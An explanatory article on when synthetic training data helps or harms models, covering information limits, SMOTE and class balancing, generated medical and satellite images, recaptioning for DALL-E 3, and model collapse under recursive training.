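# When Synthetic Training Data Helps and When It Harms

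## What synthetic training data is and what it can add

Synthetic training data is data that a model or an algorithm produces and that developers use to train another model, or a later version of the same one. It can be an image, a paragraph of text, a solved mathematics problem, a row in a table of patients, or a judgement such as "this email is spam". Real data consists of examples that people wrote or recorded from the world, with labels from people or from measured outcomes. Developers use synthetic data when real data is scarce, costly, private or unbalanced, and they now use it to train models ranging from small medical classifiers to the largest language models.

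Synthetic data has had uneven results. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, cite machine-checked synthetic problems that brought models to olympiad level in geometry, but also models that lost ability after repeated training on their own output. A common rule of thumb is that synthetic data should add to human data rather than replace it. Whether this rule is good depends on what the machine supplies in a given case and where it gets its information.

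### Training sets, labels and distributions

A machine-learning model learns from a collection of examples called a training set. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph of a mole, with a label, such as "benign". Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the label as the "answer" or "result" part of the example. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions come close to the labels. Because a model can do well on examples it has in effect memorised, developers measure its performance on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training.

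A distribution is the range of cases a source produces and how often each kind occurs. Patients at clinics in different countries, for example, follow different distributions. Under Google's definition of machine learning, a model's predictions are expected to be useful only for new data from the same distribution as its training data. This condition causes much of the trouble with rare cases, which make up the tail of a distribution. The training data contains few of them, and the model may be used on more of them or on different ones.

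Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, which gives it a broad base of information. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, for example by fine-tuning it on a smaller, more specific dataset. Post-training takes a lot of human labour, though a shift towards synthetic data is reducing the amount.

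### Synthetic examples and synthetic labels

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier for skin diseases and has 10,000 photographs, 50 of which show a rare condition. A machine could help in two different ways.

The developer could ask an image generator for 1,000 pictures of the rare condition and add them to the real photographs. Each synthetic picture gets the rare condition as its label because that is what the developer requested. It doesn't show a real patient, and it may not look like the disease. This is augmentation, because all the real photographs stay in the training set.

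Suppose instead that no dermatologist has yet read the 10,000 photographs, and the hospital has a model make the diagnoses. This is substitution, because the pictures are real but the synthetic labels replace judgements that people would otherwise have made. The errors also differ from those in generated images, which can show a disease that does not exist. Here, a real patient's photograph gets the wrong diagnosis, and if the labelling model systematically misses the rare condition, the classifier will learn to miss it too. Overall accuracy can hide the problem. A labeller that never diagnosed the rare condition could still be right about 9,950 of the 10,000 photographs, or 99.5 per cent. Dermatologists would have to label a sample themselves to expose the error and correct for it.

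The two distinctions need not coincide. For instance, a hospital that discarded its real photographs and trained on drawings alone would be substituting examples. Li and colleagues' definition is broad enough to cover all of this. They count supervision as synthetic if an automated pipeline produced it, whether it is a text, a preference between two answers, a reward, or a worked solution that passed a check. By that definition, a training set in which every question is real can still depend heavily on synthetic supervision.

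### What counts as success

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, give augmentation a formal definition. A developer holds a base dataset $S_{base}$, a sample from some distribution $P$, and training on it yields a model $\theta_{base}$. A generator produces synthetic data from an augmentation source, $S_{aug}$. This source may be the base dataset itself, but it may also be a dataset from elsewhere, a pre-trained model, or domain knowledge such as a model of causes and effects. Training on the base data and the synthetic data together yields a second model, $\theta_{aug}$. The cases that the finished model will meet follow a target distribution $Q$, and $L_Q(\theta)$ stands for a model's error on those cases. Augmentation succeeds if

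$$L_Q(\theta_{aug}) < L_Q(\theta_{base}).$$

This condition does not depend on realism, since a crude synthetic photograph can lower the error and a convincing one can raise it. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, argues more generally that one can judge the quality of synthetic data only in relation to a purpose. Offenhuber's example is a Microsoft dataset of computer-rendered faces with randomised features and lighting. The faces may not match the make-up of any real population, but they do not need to if a model trained on them recognises real people.

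The condition also concerns $Q$, not $P$. For the hospital, $P$ describes the patients its staff happened to photograph. If a rural screening service will use the classifier, $Q$ describes the people who come to that service, who may be older, have darker skin, or arrive at an earlier stage of the disease.

### What a generator can and cannot add

Kulynych and colleagues use the term "bootstrapped augmentation" for adding synthetic data that comes from the base dataset itself. The hospital trains a generator on its own photographs and uses it to make more pictures of the rare condition. If all 50 real pictures show the condition on pale skin, the generator's input contains no information about how it looks on dark skin. A thousand more pictures will reproduce the gap and may widen it, because the pale-skinned version now takes up a larger share of the training set.

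Li and colleagues derive this limit from a standard result of information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be the truth about the task, $D$ the data and $Z$ the trained model. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the amount by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If training draws on nothing except $D$ and random numbers, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D).$$

The synthetic pictures are an intermediate step in a calculation that starts from $D$, so the model cannot end up with more information about the disease than the original photographs held, no matter how many pictures the generator produces.

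In *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) prove a parallel result for statistical estimation. The probability of observing the real and synthetic samples together is a product of two factors, one for each sample. The synthetic sample's factor depends only on the real sample, not on the unknown quantity being estimated, so it drops out of any calculation of how precisely the data determine that quantity. They compare this to the bootstrap, which draws new samples from existing observations. Resampling the data from 50 patients a million times does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 50 patients.

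Both results limit information rather than accuracy, and Dale and colleagues explicitly exclude predictive models from their argument. A model rarely extracts everything its data contain, so it can usually improve somewhat without exceeding the limit. A classifier divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each class, which meet at decision boundaries. With only 50 rare examples, a flexible model may bend the boundary tightly around each one and then miss a new patient who falls in between. Synthetic examples in the gaps smooth the boundary, an effect statisticians call regularisation. Kulynych and colleagues accept that this can help but don't expect it to help much. In the studies they cite, bootstrapped generation did about as well as simple methods such as repeating the rare examples, or modestly better.

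The claim that computation adds nothing also faces a more general objection. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that classical information theory assumes a learner with unlimited computing power, who already sees everything the data imply. Real learners have limited computing power, so computation can bring out structure they can use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules of the game, without studying human games. The objection seems right, but it offers the hospital little help. The rules of chess determine who wins at the end of any line of play, so enough calculation can uncover good moves. Fifty photographs of pale skin don't contain the information needed to work out how the disease looks on dark skin, however much computation is used.

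For that the hospital needs an outside source. If $S$ is a signal from beyond the dataset, the limit of Li and colleagues becomes

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D),$$

where the last term is whatever $S$ reveals about the task that $D$ does not. A generator that had trained on photographs from many other hospitals could contribute such information. So could unlabelled photographs from the rural screening service.

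Synthetic data can also add the developer's own knowledge. Dale and colleagues give the example of rotating the images in a training set. The rotated copies contain no new scenes, but they convey the developer's knowledge that turning a picture does not change what it shows. In a complicated model, this may be the easiest way to include that knowledge.

Outside knowledge can be mistaken. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Amazon adds synthetic résumés to a biased hiring algorithm's training data to represent women better. Whoever generates them has to assume what the missing résumés would have looked like. Depending on how good those assumptions are, the enlarged dataset may be more or less faithful to reality than the one Amazon collected.

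### The problem of testing

A developer who doubts the assumption can test the result, but Kulynych and colleagues identify a circular problem. To find out whether augmentation lowered the error on $Q$, the developer has to run both models on labelled real cases from $Q$, and a shortage of such cases is often why the developer wanted synthetic data. The hospital can always test on photographs of its own patients, and may well see an improvement, but that test measures the error on $P$. If $P$ and $Q$ differ systematically, the improvement may vanish or turn into a loss at the screening service, and nobody at the hospital could tell.

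More synthetic data does not help with this. Developers have long checked synthetic cases of a rare class by finding the nearest real case in the training set and seeing whether it belongs to that class. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) examines this check. Many generators make a new case by interpolating between two real ones. The nearest real case is then often one of those two, so the new case passes whether or not it is any good. Hassanat and colleagues conclude that synthetic data "cannot certify itself", and that a fair check requires real cases the generator has never seen. Machine-made labels in a test set raise a similar problem. Offenhuber notes that the "ground truth" used to score a model is sometimes itself another model's output, so a high score shows only that the two models agree.

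A developer with too little real data to train a classifier may still have enough to test one. Training data has to convey everything that distinguishes the condition across ages, skin tones and parts of the body, while a test estimates a single number. Kulynych and colleagues roughly estimate that a developer may have hundreds of real cases from the target distribution, which is enough for a test, when training would require thousands. Simple arithmetic supports this estimate. If a classifier recognises 80 per cent of rare cases, a test on 25 of them has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 percentage points, and a test on 400 has a margin of about 4. Four hundred cases would therefore be enough to detect a large gain, but not to confirm a gain of one or two points.

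Hassanat and colleagues reach a similar number with a different method. They used real cases withheld from the generator to estimate what share of synthetic cases falls where the common class actually predominates. With only 35 withheld cases of the rare class, the estimate was too high by 0.28 on a diabetes dataset and by 0.53 on a spam dataset. With a few hundred, the error fell to 0.02 or less.

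The hospital's 50 photographs are therefore too few to divide between training and testing. Setting half of them aside would take half the rare cases out of the training set, and the test set would still be too small to give a clear result. The hospital would do better to collect a few hundred labelled cases from the screening service before spending money on a generator. If it cannot get them, it cannot tell whether the generator helped.

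### An outside source that passed a test: image captions

Kulynych and colleagues' clearest success comes from text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written prompt. These models train on web pictures and the text found beside them, which is often an advertisement, a file name or a few words about the main subject. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt at OpenAI to replace this text. The researchers trained a captioning model, then fine-tuned it on a small dataset of long descriptions that covered background, colours, style and any visible writing. This model wrote new captions for every image in the training set. The small dataset was the outside source of information about what a thorough description contains, which the web captions lacked.

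They trained three identical image models on the same pictures but with different captions. The first used only the original captions. The second used short synthetic captions 95 per cent of the time and original ones for the rest, and the third used long synthetic captions in the same proportion. Each model then produced 50,000 images, and an automatic measure scored how well each image matched a caption. Both models trained on synthetic captions did slightly better than the first when the test used original captions, and the model trained on long captions did markedly better when the test used long synthetic ones. The smaller gain is stronger evidence, because the larger one came from a test in the captioner's own style. In a further comparison, models improved as the share of synthetic captions rose, up to 95 per cent, the highest share tested.

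OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on that mixture. On Drawbench, an established set of difficult prompts, an automatic judge rated 70.4 per cent of its images correct, against 49.0 per cent for DALL-E 2. Betker and colleagues warn against crediting the captions with the whole difference, because DALL-E 3 had many other improvements. They also had GPT-4 expand users' short prompts into long descriptions, which raised the score to 81.0 per cent. In the formal account's terms, the expansion moved the target distribution closer to the training data.

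Re-captioning has since become standard industry practice, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). Experiments for *i1* (2026), an openly published recipe for such models, showed that several synthetic captions per image work better than one, and that the advantage is larger when there are few images.

Kulynych and colleagues classify all this as augmentation, which is fair for the pictures, since they remain real. The captions are closer to substitution, because 95% of the time the model trains on a machine's description instead of the image's original text. This worked because the machine's descriptions were better than the original text, and prompts from outside the training set were available to confirm it. The captioner's weaknesses also carried over to DALL-E 3. The captioner was unreliable about where objects stood in relation to one another, and DALL-E 3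 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of". The captioner also invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL-E 3 had trouble drawing particular species on request.

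## Generated examples of rare classes in records and images

Most of the evidence on synthetic examples of rare classes comes from tables in which each row describes a patient, a payment or a machine. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, and 100 of those patients later developed a disease. As with the skin photographs, a classifier that never predicts the disease will be 99% accurate but miss every patient who developed it. Many developers respond by balancing the classes, which means copying the 100 records or generating new ones until both classes are the same size.

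### Interpolated records

The standard way to make new ones comes from Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*. The name stands for "synthetic minority over-sampling technique". The algorithm takes a real record of the rare class, $x_i$, finds its five nearest neighbours within that class, picks one of them at random, $x_j$, and creates

$$x_{new} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i),$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one patient is 40 years old with a blood pressure of 150, and a neighbour is 60 with a blood pressure of 130, then $\lambda = 0.25$ gives a synthetic patient aged 45 with a blood pressure of 145. The new record lies on the straight line between the two real ones and gets the rare class as its label. (The pseudo-code in the original paper draws a fresh $\lambda$ for every attribute, which puts the new record somewhere in the box between the two patients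 instead of on the line.)

Chawla and colleagues were thinking of decision trees, which classify a record by a series of yes-or-no questions about its values. A tree trained on copies of the same few records ends up with a tight boundary around each one. Interpolated records smooth out these boundaries. On mammography data with 260 abnormal cases and 10,923 normal ones, heavy copying produced much bigger trees than SMOTE did, and the bigger trees were worse at recognising the abnormal cases.

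SMOTE adds no information about patients unlike those already in the table. To balance its classes, the hospital would need 9,800 synthetic patients. Its 100 real patients, with five neighbours each, form at most 500 pairs, so each pair would have to supply about 20 records. No synthetic patient could be older than the oldest real one or have a combination of symptoms that doesn't lie between those of two real patients. All SMOTE adds is the assumption that any record between those of two ill patients also describes an ill patient. This is often reasonable for close neighbours, but it fails where the records in between belong to healthy patients.

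The synthetic patients also vary too little, because mixing two records averages out their differences. If the algorithm chose $x_j$ at random from the whole class, the variance of the synthetic records would be only two-thirds that of the real ones. Choosing near neighbours reduces this shrinkage, but near neighbours are scarce when a table has many columns. Blagus and Lusa (2013) found that on such tables SMOTE leaves the class average unchanged, reduces variability and does little to help most classifiers, according to the survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026).

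### How balancing distorts predicted risks

A doctor deciding on surgery needs to know whether a patient's risk is 5 per cent or 50. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 5 in every 100 patients with a score of 5 per cent fall ill. Balancing the classes with extra records destroys calibration, whether the records are copies or interpolations, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error.

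The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If $\pi$ is the share of ill patients in the training data, then the odds that a patient with record $x$ is ill are

$$\text{odds}(\text{ill} \mid x) = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{ill})}{P(x \mid \text{well})}.$$

The second factor measures how much more typical the record is of ill patients than of well ones, and copying ill patients' records does not change it. The first factor rises from 1/99, when 1 per cent of patients are ill, to 1, when half are. Balancing therefore multiplies every patient's odds by 99. A patient with a true risk of 5 per cent has odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of 5.21, or a probability of 5.21/6.21, about 84 per cent.

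| True risk | Score after balancing from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 96% |

To correct a score, the developer divides the odds by 99 again. If $q$ is the score from the balanced model, the true risk is

$$p = \frac{q}{q + 99\,(1-q)}.$$

For other rare classes, $(1-\pi)/\pi$ takes the place of 99, with $\pi$ as the share before balancing.

The second row of the table shows why balancing seems to work. Most software assigns a case to the rare class when its score passes 50 per cent. In the unbalanced model hardly anyone reaches that score, so the classifier finds almost no ill patients. In the balanced model everyone with a true risk above 1 per cent reaches it. The developer could have flagged the same people by leaving the data alone and lowering the threshold to 1 per cent. Multiplying all the odds by the same number also keeps the patients in the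 same order, so it cannot make the model better at telling ill patients from well ones.

Experiments agree closely with this arithmetic. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, trained logistic regression models on simulated patients. They measured the calibration intercept, the amount to add to the logarithm of the odds to make the predictions right on average. The natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6, so balancing a 1 per cent class should give an intercept of about −4.6, and the median intercepts were −4.5 or lower. For a 10 per cent class the theory predicts −2.2, and the medians were −2.1 or lower. Without balancing, the medians were close to zero, and a correction like the one above brought those of the balanced models close to zero too.

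The correction is exact only if the added records follow the same distribution as the real ones. Copies do, but SMOTE's records are too alike. In the same simulations, SMOTE also made the probabilities too extreme, which multiplying all the odds by one factor does not fix. Intharah and colleagues report that Carriero and colleagues (2025) found similar damage in more complex machine-learning models, and that recalibration could not always undo it. A hospital that needs probabilities is better off not balancing the classes.

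### SMOTE against a moved threshold

Balancing might still be worthwhile if the synthetic records made the model better at ranking patients. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, of which 20 per cent were malignant. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without balancing. At the default threshold of 50 per cent, the unbalanced model caught only about 30 per cent of the malignant tumours. Balancing the data, or lowering the threshold to 19 per cent, raised this to between 69 and 75 per cent, at a similar cost in false alarms. Only the balanced models exaggerated the risk, however, and with a threshold of 30 per cent or more their use would have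 done more harm than good by the study's measure of clinical benefit.

Logistic regression is a simple model, and SMOTE's inventors had worked with other models. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, compared seven kinds of classifier on 73 datasets. When they chose each method's settings on separate validation data, balancing raised the AUC of five of the seven, including decision trees and small neural networks. It did not help XGBoost or CatBoost, two widely used methods that combine many trees, and CatBoost without balancing had the highest average AUC. With a fixed 50 per cent threshold, balancing improved every classifier on a measure that depends on the threshold, but simply copying rare examples worked about as well as SMOTE. Once the researchers tuned the threshold, the benefit remained for only two weak classifiers, one of which produces no probabilities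 and so has no threshold to tune.

The best evidence in SMOTE's favour is a benchmark by Kovács (2019), which Intharah and colleagues describe. Across 104 datasets, SMOTE raised the average AUC of all four classifiers tested, for example from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. But the benchmark left out strong tree ensembles, class weighting and tuned thresholds, so it does not conflict with the finding that SMOTE mainly helps weak classifiers.

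Intharah and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 106 datasets with six classifiers. The apparent value of SMOTE depended almost entirely on the measure. On the G-mean, which combines the share of rare cases found with the share of common cases correctly classified, SMOTE beat unbalanced data in 83.5 per cent of the 636 combinations of dataset and classifier. On AUC it won in 49.7 per cent, no better than chance, and on a stricter measure of ranking that penalises false alarms it won in only 34.3 per cent. The G-mean rewards any shift of the threshold towards the rare class, and for the two tree ensembles a tuned threshold without synthetic data beat SMOTE on that measure as well.

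In the comparison with those ensembles, giving each rare record more weight during training did not differ significantly from SMOTE on any of the four measures. Weighting is simpler, since it requires no new records, but it inflates the probabilities in the same way because counting a record 99 times has the same effect as adding 98 copies.

The pattern also holds for models that hospitals might use. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, asked the developers of several published clinical models to retrain them with only the class balance changed. Across ten datasets with 605,842 patients, SMOTE lowered the AUC by 0.01. Balancing also worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, raising it by 0.029 to 0.080. These increases are large, given that a model that assigns every patient a 5 per cent risk of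 a disease that affects 5 per cent of them has a Brier score of only 0.048.

SMOTE has a good reputation partly because researchers have often tested it badly. Intharah and colleagues examined 69 papers that proposed a method, and the proposed method ranked first in 68 of them. About half of the studies in their collection chose settings using results on the evaluation data, and Elor and Averbuch-Elor showed that this practice alone makes SMOTE look better than no balancing. Other developers balance the whole table before they split off a test set. Some synthetic training records then lie between a training patient and a test patient, so the model has in effect trained on some information from the test set. From a random sample, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37 per cent of published applications make this mistake. They cite more than 20 studies of premature birth whose near-perfect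 scores fell sharply when Vandewiele and colleagues (2021) split the data first.

For tables, SMOTE rarely beats a strong classifier with a tuned threshold. This finding applies to interpolation, not to synthetic tables in general. In a further test by Intharah and colleagues, the strongest classifier was TabPFN, a type of model trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables. It learns from those tables how columns generally relate, which the hospital's 100 patients could not supply. Adding SMOTE records to the hospital-sized datasets in that test made TabPFN worse.

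### Images from an outside source

Image researchers call this problem long-tailed recognition, where a dataset has many classes and most have few examples. According to Intharah and colleagues, the leading remedies are more like moving a threshold than like SMOTE. They adjust how much each class counts during training, or adjust the scores afterwards. Kang and colleagues (2020), for instance, trained a network's visual features on the unbalanced images, then retrained only the last step, the classifier, on balanced ones. This worked better than balancing from the start.

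Image generators could in principle do more than SMOTE because they can draw on outside data. Developers usually start with a diffusion model that has already been trained on a very large number of other pictures. This kind of model learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step.

The most encouraging medical example is *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena and colleagues, 2024). As Kulynych and colleagues describe the study, the researchers wanted a diagnostic classifier to work for patient groups that were rare in the labelled training data, and at hospitals that had supplied none of it. They trained diffusion models on outside image collections, including unlabelled images from the hospitals where the classifier would be used. They could then generate images of a particular diagnosis in a particular demographic group to fill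 specific gaps in the training set. Classifiers trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images performed more evenly across groups and better at new sites.

Even without a diagnosis, the unlabelled images show what a hospital's patients, cameras and lighting look like, and collecting them is much cheaper than paying specialists to read them. The generator can learn the look of a site from these images and the signs of the disease from labelled ones, then combine the two. The method depends on that combination being right, which only labelled cases from the new site can confirm.

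### Rare diseases in photographs of faces

Some genetic disorders produce recognisable facial features, but photographs of patients, especially children, are scarce and sensitive. In *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested augmentation on ten such disorders. They added as many as 1,727 synthetic faces to 1,289 real training photographs, which included between 41 and 312 for each disorder, and tested two recognition models on 558 photographs of other patients.

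Average accuracy rose modestly. In the model that uses photographs alone, it rose from 89.2 to at best 90.2 per cent, about as much as repeated training runs varied. In the model that also uses clinical notes, it rose from 68.8 to 74.3 per cent. The effects varied widely by disorder. In the photograph-only model, accuracy rose by as much as 17.5 percentage points for 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, the disorder with the fewest real images, and fell by up to 5.7 points for Rubinstein-Taybi syndrome. The test contained only 19 and 35 photographs of these disorders, respectively, so the changes amount to about three more patients recognised and two fewer.

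Even the larger average gain is hard to attribute to the synthetic faces. Liao and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so the model that reads notes made about 1.7 times as many updates with all the synthetic faces as it did without them. Adding the faces also changed the proportion of training examples that came with notes. The researchers also chose the best version of each model by its score on the same 558 photographs they used to report the results. They acknowledge all three problems, and a gain of one point could easily disappear in a test without them.

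Feng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, went further and removed the real photographs from training. Their synthetic set contained 100 faces for each of 103 rare childhood conditions. They trained six kinds of model on sets of increasing size and tested them on real photographs. The table gives the percentage of test photographs for which a model's top prediction was correct. Random guessing would score about 1 per cent.

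| Model | Real photographs only | 8,000 synthetic | 10,000 synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 6.9 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| DenseNet | 15.9 | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| FaceNet | 9.9 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| VGG | 11.7 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| Swin-T | 14.3 | 12.4 | 5.3 |
| CLIP | 3.1 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

At 8,000 images, synthetic training clearly beat real training for FaceNet and CLIP, matched it for ResNet and fell short of it for the other three models. Feng and colleagues conclude that synthetic data can be a viable alternative to real data under the right conditions. This is fair for particular models, but a developer can also choose the model, and the best result came from real photographs, at 15.9 per cent against 13.3 per cent for synthetic ones. All of these results are too low for diagnosis.

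The phrase "synthetic data alone" also needs qualifying, because the faces were generated with DreamBooth, a method that adapts an existing diffusion model to a handful of example pictures, in this case real photographs of children with each condition. Training the classifier on synthetic faces instead of real ones may help hospitals share data, but somebody still had to collect and diagnose the real cases.

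All six models got worse when the training set grew from 8,000 to 10,000 images, and two of them lost more than half their accuracy. Feng and colleagues had ranked the synthetic faces by their resemblance to real patients and added the closest matches first, so the last 2,000 images were the ones that resembled real patients least. The drop therefore does not establish a limit on how much synthetic data a model can use. Redundant images should have left accuracy roughly unchanged, so the size of the drop suggests that many of the late additions were misleading. Testing the effect of quantity alone would require adding images of equal quality.

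### Generated images tend to be easy cases

In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) compared a generator with the simpler alternative of transforming the real photographs, which neither study of faces did. They were building a system to help robots recognise injuries after a disaster, and had 362 photographs of 211 people and medical manikins with simulated wounds. Four hours of staging and photography typically yielded 8 to 16 usable pictures, whereas a generator could make 2,000 for each class in less than two days.

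The researchers used each of seven generative methods to enlarge the training set for five recognition tasks to 2,000 images a class. Their baseline was AugMix, which applies random simple transformations to a real photograph and blends the results. The main measure was recall averaged over the classes, so a classifier that always gave the most common answer would score 50 per cent on a two-class task. The classifiers trained only on the real photographs got that score.

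No generator beat AugMix consistently. OpenAI's general image generator gave the best result on severe bleeding, at 82.5 per cent, but in a second experiment with another kind of classifier it scored 15 points below AugMix on the same task. In that experiment, the three methods that make variations of a particular real photograph averaged about 4 to 7 points above AugMix over the five tasks, while the four that produce new pictures without starting from a particular photograph averaged about 2 to 14 points below it. Staying close to real photographs therefore seems safer, though the advantage is uncertain because the tests involved only about 60 people and one result, a gain of 33 points on head injuries, accounts for most of the highest average.

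Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of industrial welds, starting from 500 real images per class. AugMix reached an average recall of 80.5 per cent and the five generative methods they tried reached between 75.4 and 77.8 per cent, so a scarcity of real images does not fully explain why the generative methods did worse.

They then picked about 50 good synthetic images from each of five methods and gave them to classifiers trained only on real photographs and AugMix versions of those photographs. The classifiers' recall was 11 to 45 per cent higher on the synthetic images than on comparable real ones, which suggests that the synthetic images did not show difficult or unfamiliar injuries. Many of the synthetic images were clean and well lit, with the wound in plain view, while the real ones had dirt, shadows and awkward camera angles.

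A classifier learns most about a rare class from examples near the decision boundary, such as a wound half hidden under a sleeve, and little from easy ones it would already classify correctly. The test has a weakness, since people chose synthetic images that were coherent and correctly labelled, and such images are likely to be clear. But the obvious failures they rejected would not have been useful training data either. Generators' tendency to produce typical cases is also one reason rare cases disappear when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

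Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others have had better results. They cite Azizi and colleagues, who found that diffusion images improved classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and Sagers and colleagues, who found that such images helped with skin diseases. They also cite Geng and colleagues' finding that retrieving suitable real images can work better than generating new ones. Generators may do better on ImageNet because they were trained on many similar pictures, whereas staged disaster scenes are unlike most of their training data.

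### Synthetic maps at fixed compute

*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image—label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how generated images can harm the class they were meant to help. Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal trained models to label every pixel of a satellite image as one of six classes, such as residential land, road or river. Rivers made up 0.6 per cent of the pixels and appeared in about a fifth of the scenes.

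Two generators produced the synthetic pairs. The first generated a map of the six classes, and the second generated a satellite image to match it, so every synthetic image came with its labels. The researchers trained five models on 804 real pairs, and then trained the same five on those pairs plus 804 synthetic ones. They scored each class by intersection over union, where 1 is a perfect score. For river, this is the area that the model and the human annotators both marked as river, divided by the area that either marked as river.

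Adding the synthetic pairs lowered the average river score from 0.313 to 0.256, and all five models got worse. Scores for roads, the other thin and rare class, fell by 0.031 on average. Farmland and unused land improved slightly. The average over all six classes fell by only 0.014, so anyone looking only at that figure would have missed most of the damage.

Parajuli and colleagues give three causes. The most direct is that the synthetic rivers did not match their labels. Real rivers in the valley are narrow and continuous, but the generator produced wide, broken, dark patches, and the models learned from them. To measure the mismatch, the researchers had an existing model label the synthetic images and compared its labels with the maps. From its river score of 0.057, they estimate that about 47 per cent of the river supervision in the mixed training set was wrong. This is probably too high,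 since the same model scored only 0.134 on real rivers, so many of the mismatches must have been its own errors. Comparing its scores on synthetic and real images is more informative. The model recognised synthetic rivers less than half as well as real ones, but recognised synthetic housing and unused land slightly better than real examples.

Rivers also appeared in too many of the synthetic scenes. The researchers had matched the total number of river pixels to the real data, but not the number of scenes that contained a river. About 17 per cent of the real scenes had one, compared with 30 to 34 per cent of the synthetic scenes, which had fewer river pixels each. Models trained on the mixture learned to predict rivers more often, and most of them marked rivers in more of the test images than before.

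The third cause was a sampling method meant to help. During training, the software picked scenes with rare classes more often than others, at a rate the researchers had calculated from the real data. Because so many synthetic scenes contained a river, it picked the faulty examples especially often.

These causes stem from the map generator, which had only the valley's training scenes to learn from. The image painter, by contrast, started from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model already trained on a vast range of pictures. When Parajuli and colleagues gave the painter real maps instead of generated ones, the match between image and map improved by 19 per cent. The match was then closer than the one the checking model achieved on real satellite images, which the researchers took as a warning that painted landscapes are smoother and more typical than real ones. This supports Zhang and colleagues'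 finding about easy cases, here with images that no one had hand-picked.

The experiment held compute constant by training every model for 6,000 steps on 16 examples at a time. Without synthetic data, the models trained on each of the 804 real pairs about 120 times. Adding synthetic data doubled the size of the training set, so they trained on each pair about 60 times. This is augmentation, because the real pairs stayed in the training set, but synthetic examples replaced half of the training on real ones. Parajuli and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a test of substitution at fixed compute. It shows that training on a synthetic pair was less useful than training on a real pair again.

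The experiment does not show what would happen if a team kept the 120 passes through the real data and added synthetic pairs. That would take about 12,000 steps, and a fair comparison would need a model trained for equally long on real pairs alone. The researchers also did not try a smaller share of synthetic data or compare synthetic data with strong conventional transformations of the real images. They used one division of the valley into training and test areas and one random starting point, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. A run of 3,000 steps on the real pairs alone would have shown how much of the loss came from flawed synthetic rivers and how much from seeing the real ones half as often.

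## Models trained on the output of earlier models

The generators discussed so far each made one batch of examples to train one classifier. Losses can build up when the batch instead trains another generator, whose output then trains the next. Developers may set up such a loop on purpose, or enter one by collecting text and pictures from the web, where people publish the output of earlier models. Researchers call the deterioration that can follow "model collapse", but they define the term in several conflicting ways.

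### How a rare class disappears

Suppose a hospital trains an image generator on 100 photographs from a population in which 1 per cent of patients have a rare condition. The probability that none of the photographs shows it is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Suppose also that the generator reproduces the proportions in its training set exactly. If the condition is missing from the photographs, the generator will never draw it. A second generator trained only on 100 pictures from the first will not draw it either, nor will any later generator trained the same way.

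A class that survives the first sample can still disappear in a later one. If one of the 100 photographs shows the condition, the generator draws it 1 per cent of the time, and the next sample again has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A sample that happens to include two such pictures lowers that chance to 13 per cent, but the number can fall again in the next generation, whereas a loss is permanent. The probability that the condition has disappeared is about 53 per cent after two samples and 84 per cent after ten.

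These generators make no errors in learning and are not biased against the rare class. Averaged over many such chains, the condition keeps its 1 per cent share, because it becomes more common in a few chains and vanishes from most. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that every such chain ends with a single class, and that the chance of any given class being the one left equals its original share. One chain in a hundred would therefore end with only the rare condition, and the rest would end without it.

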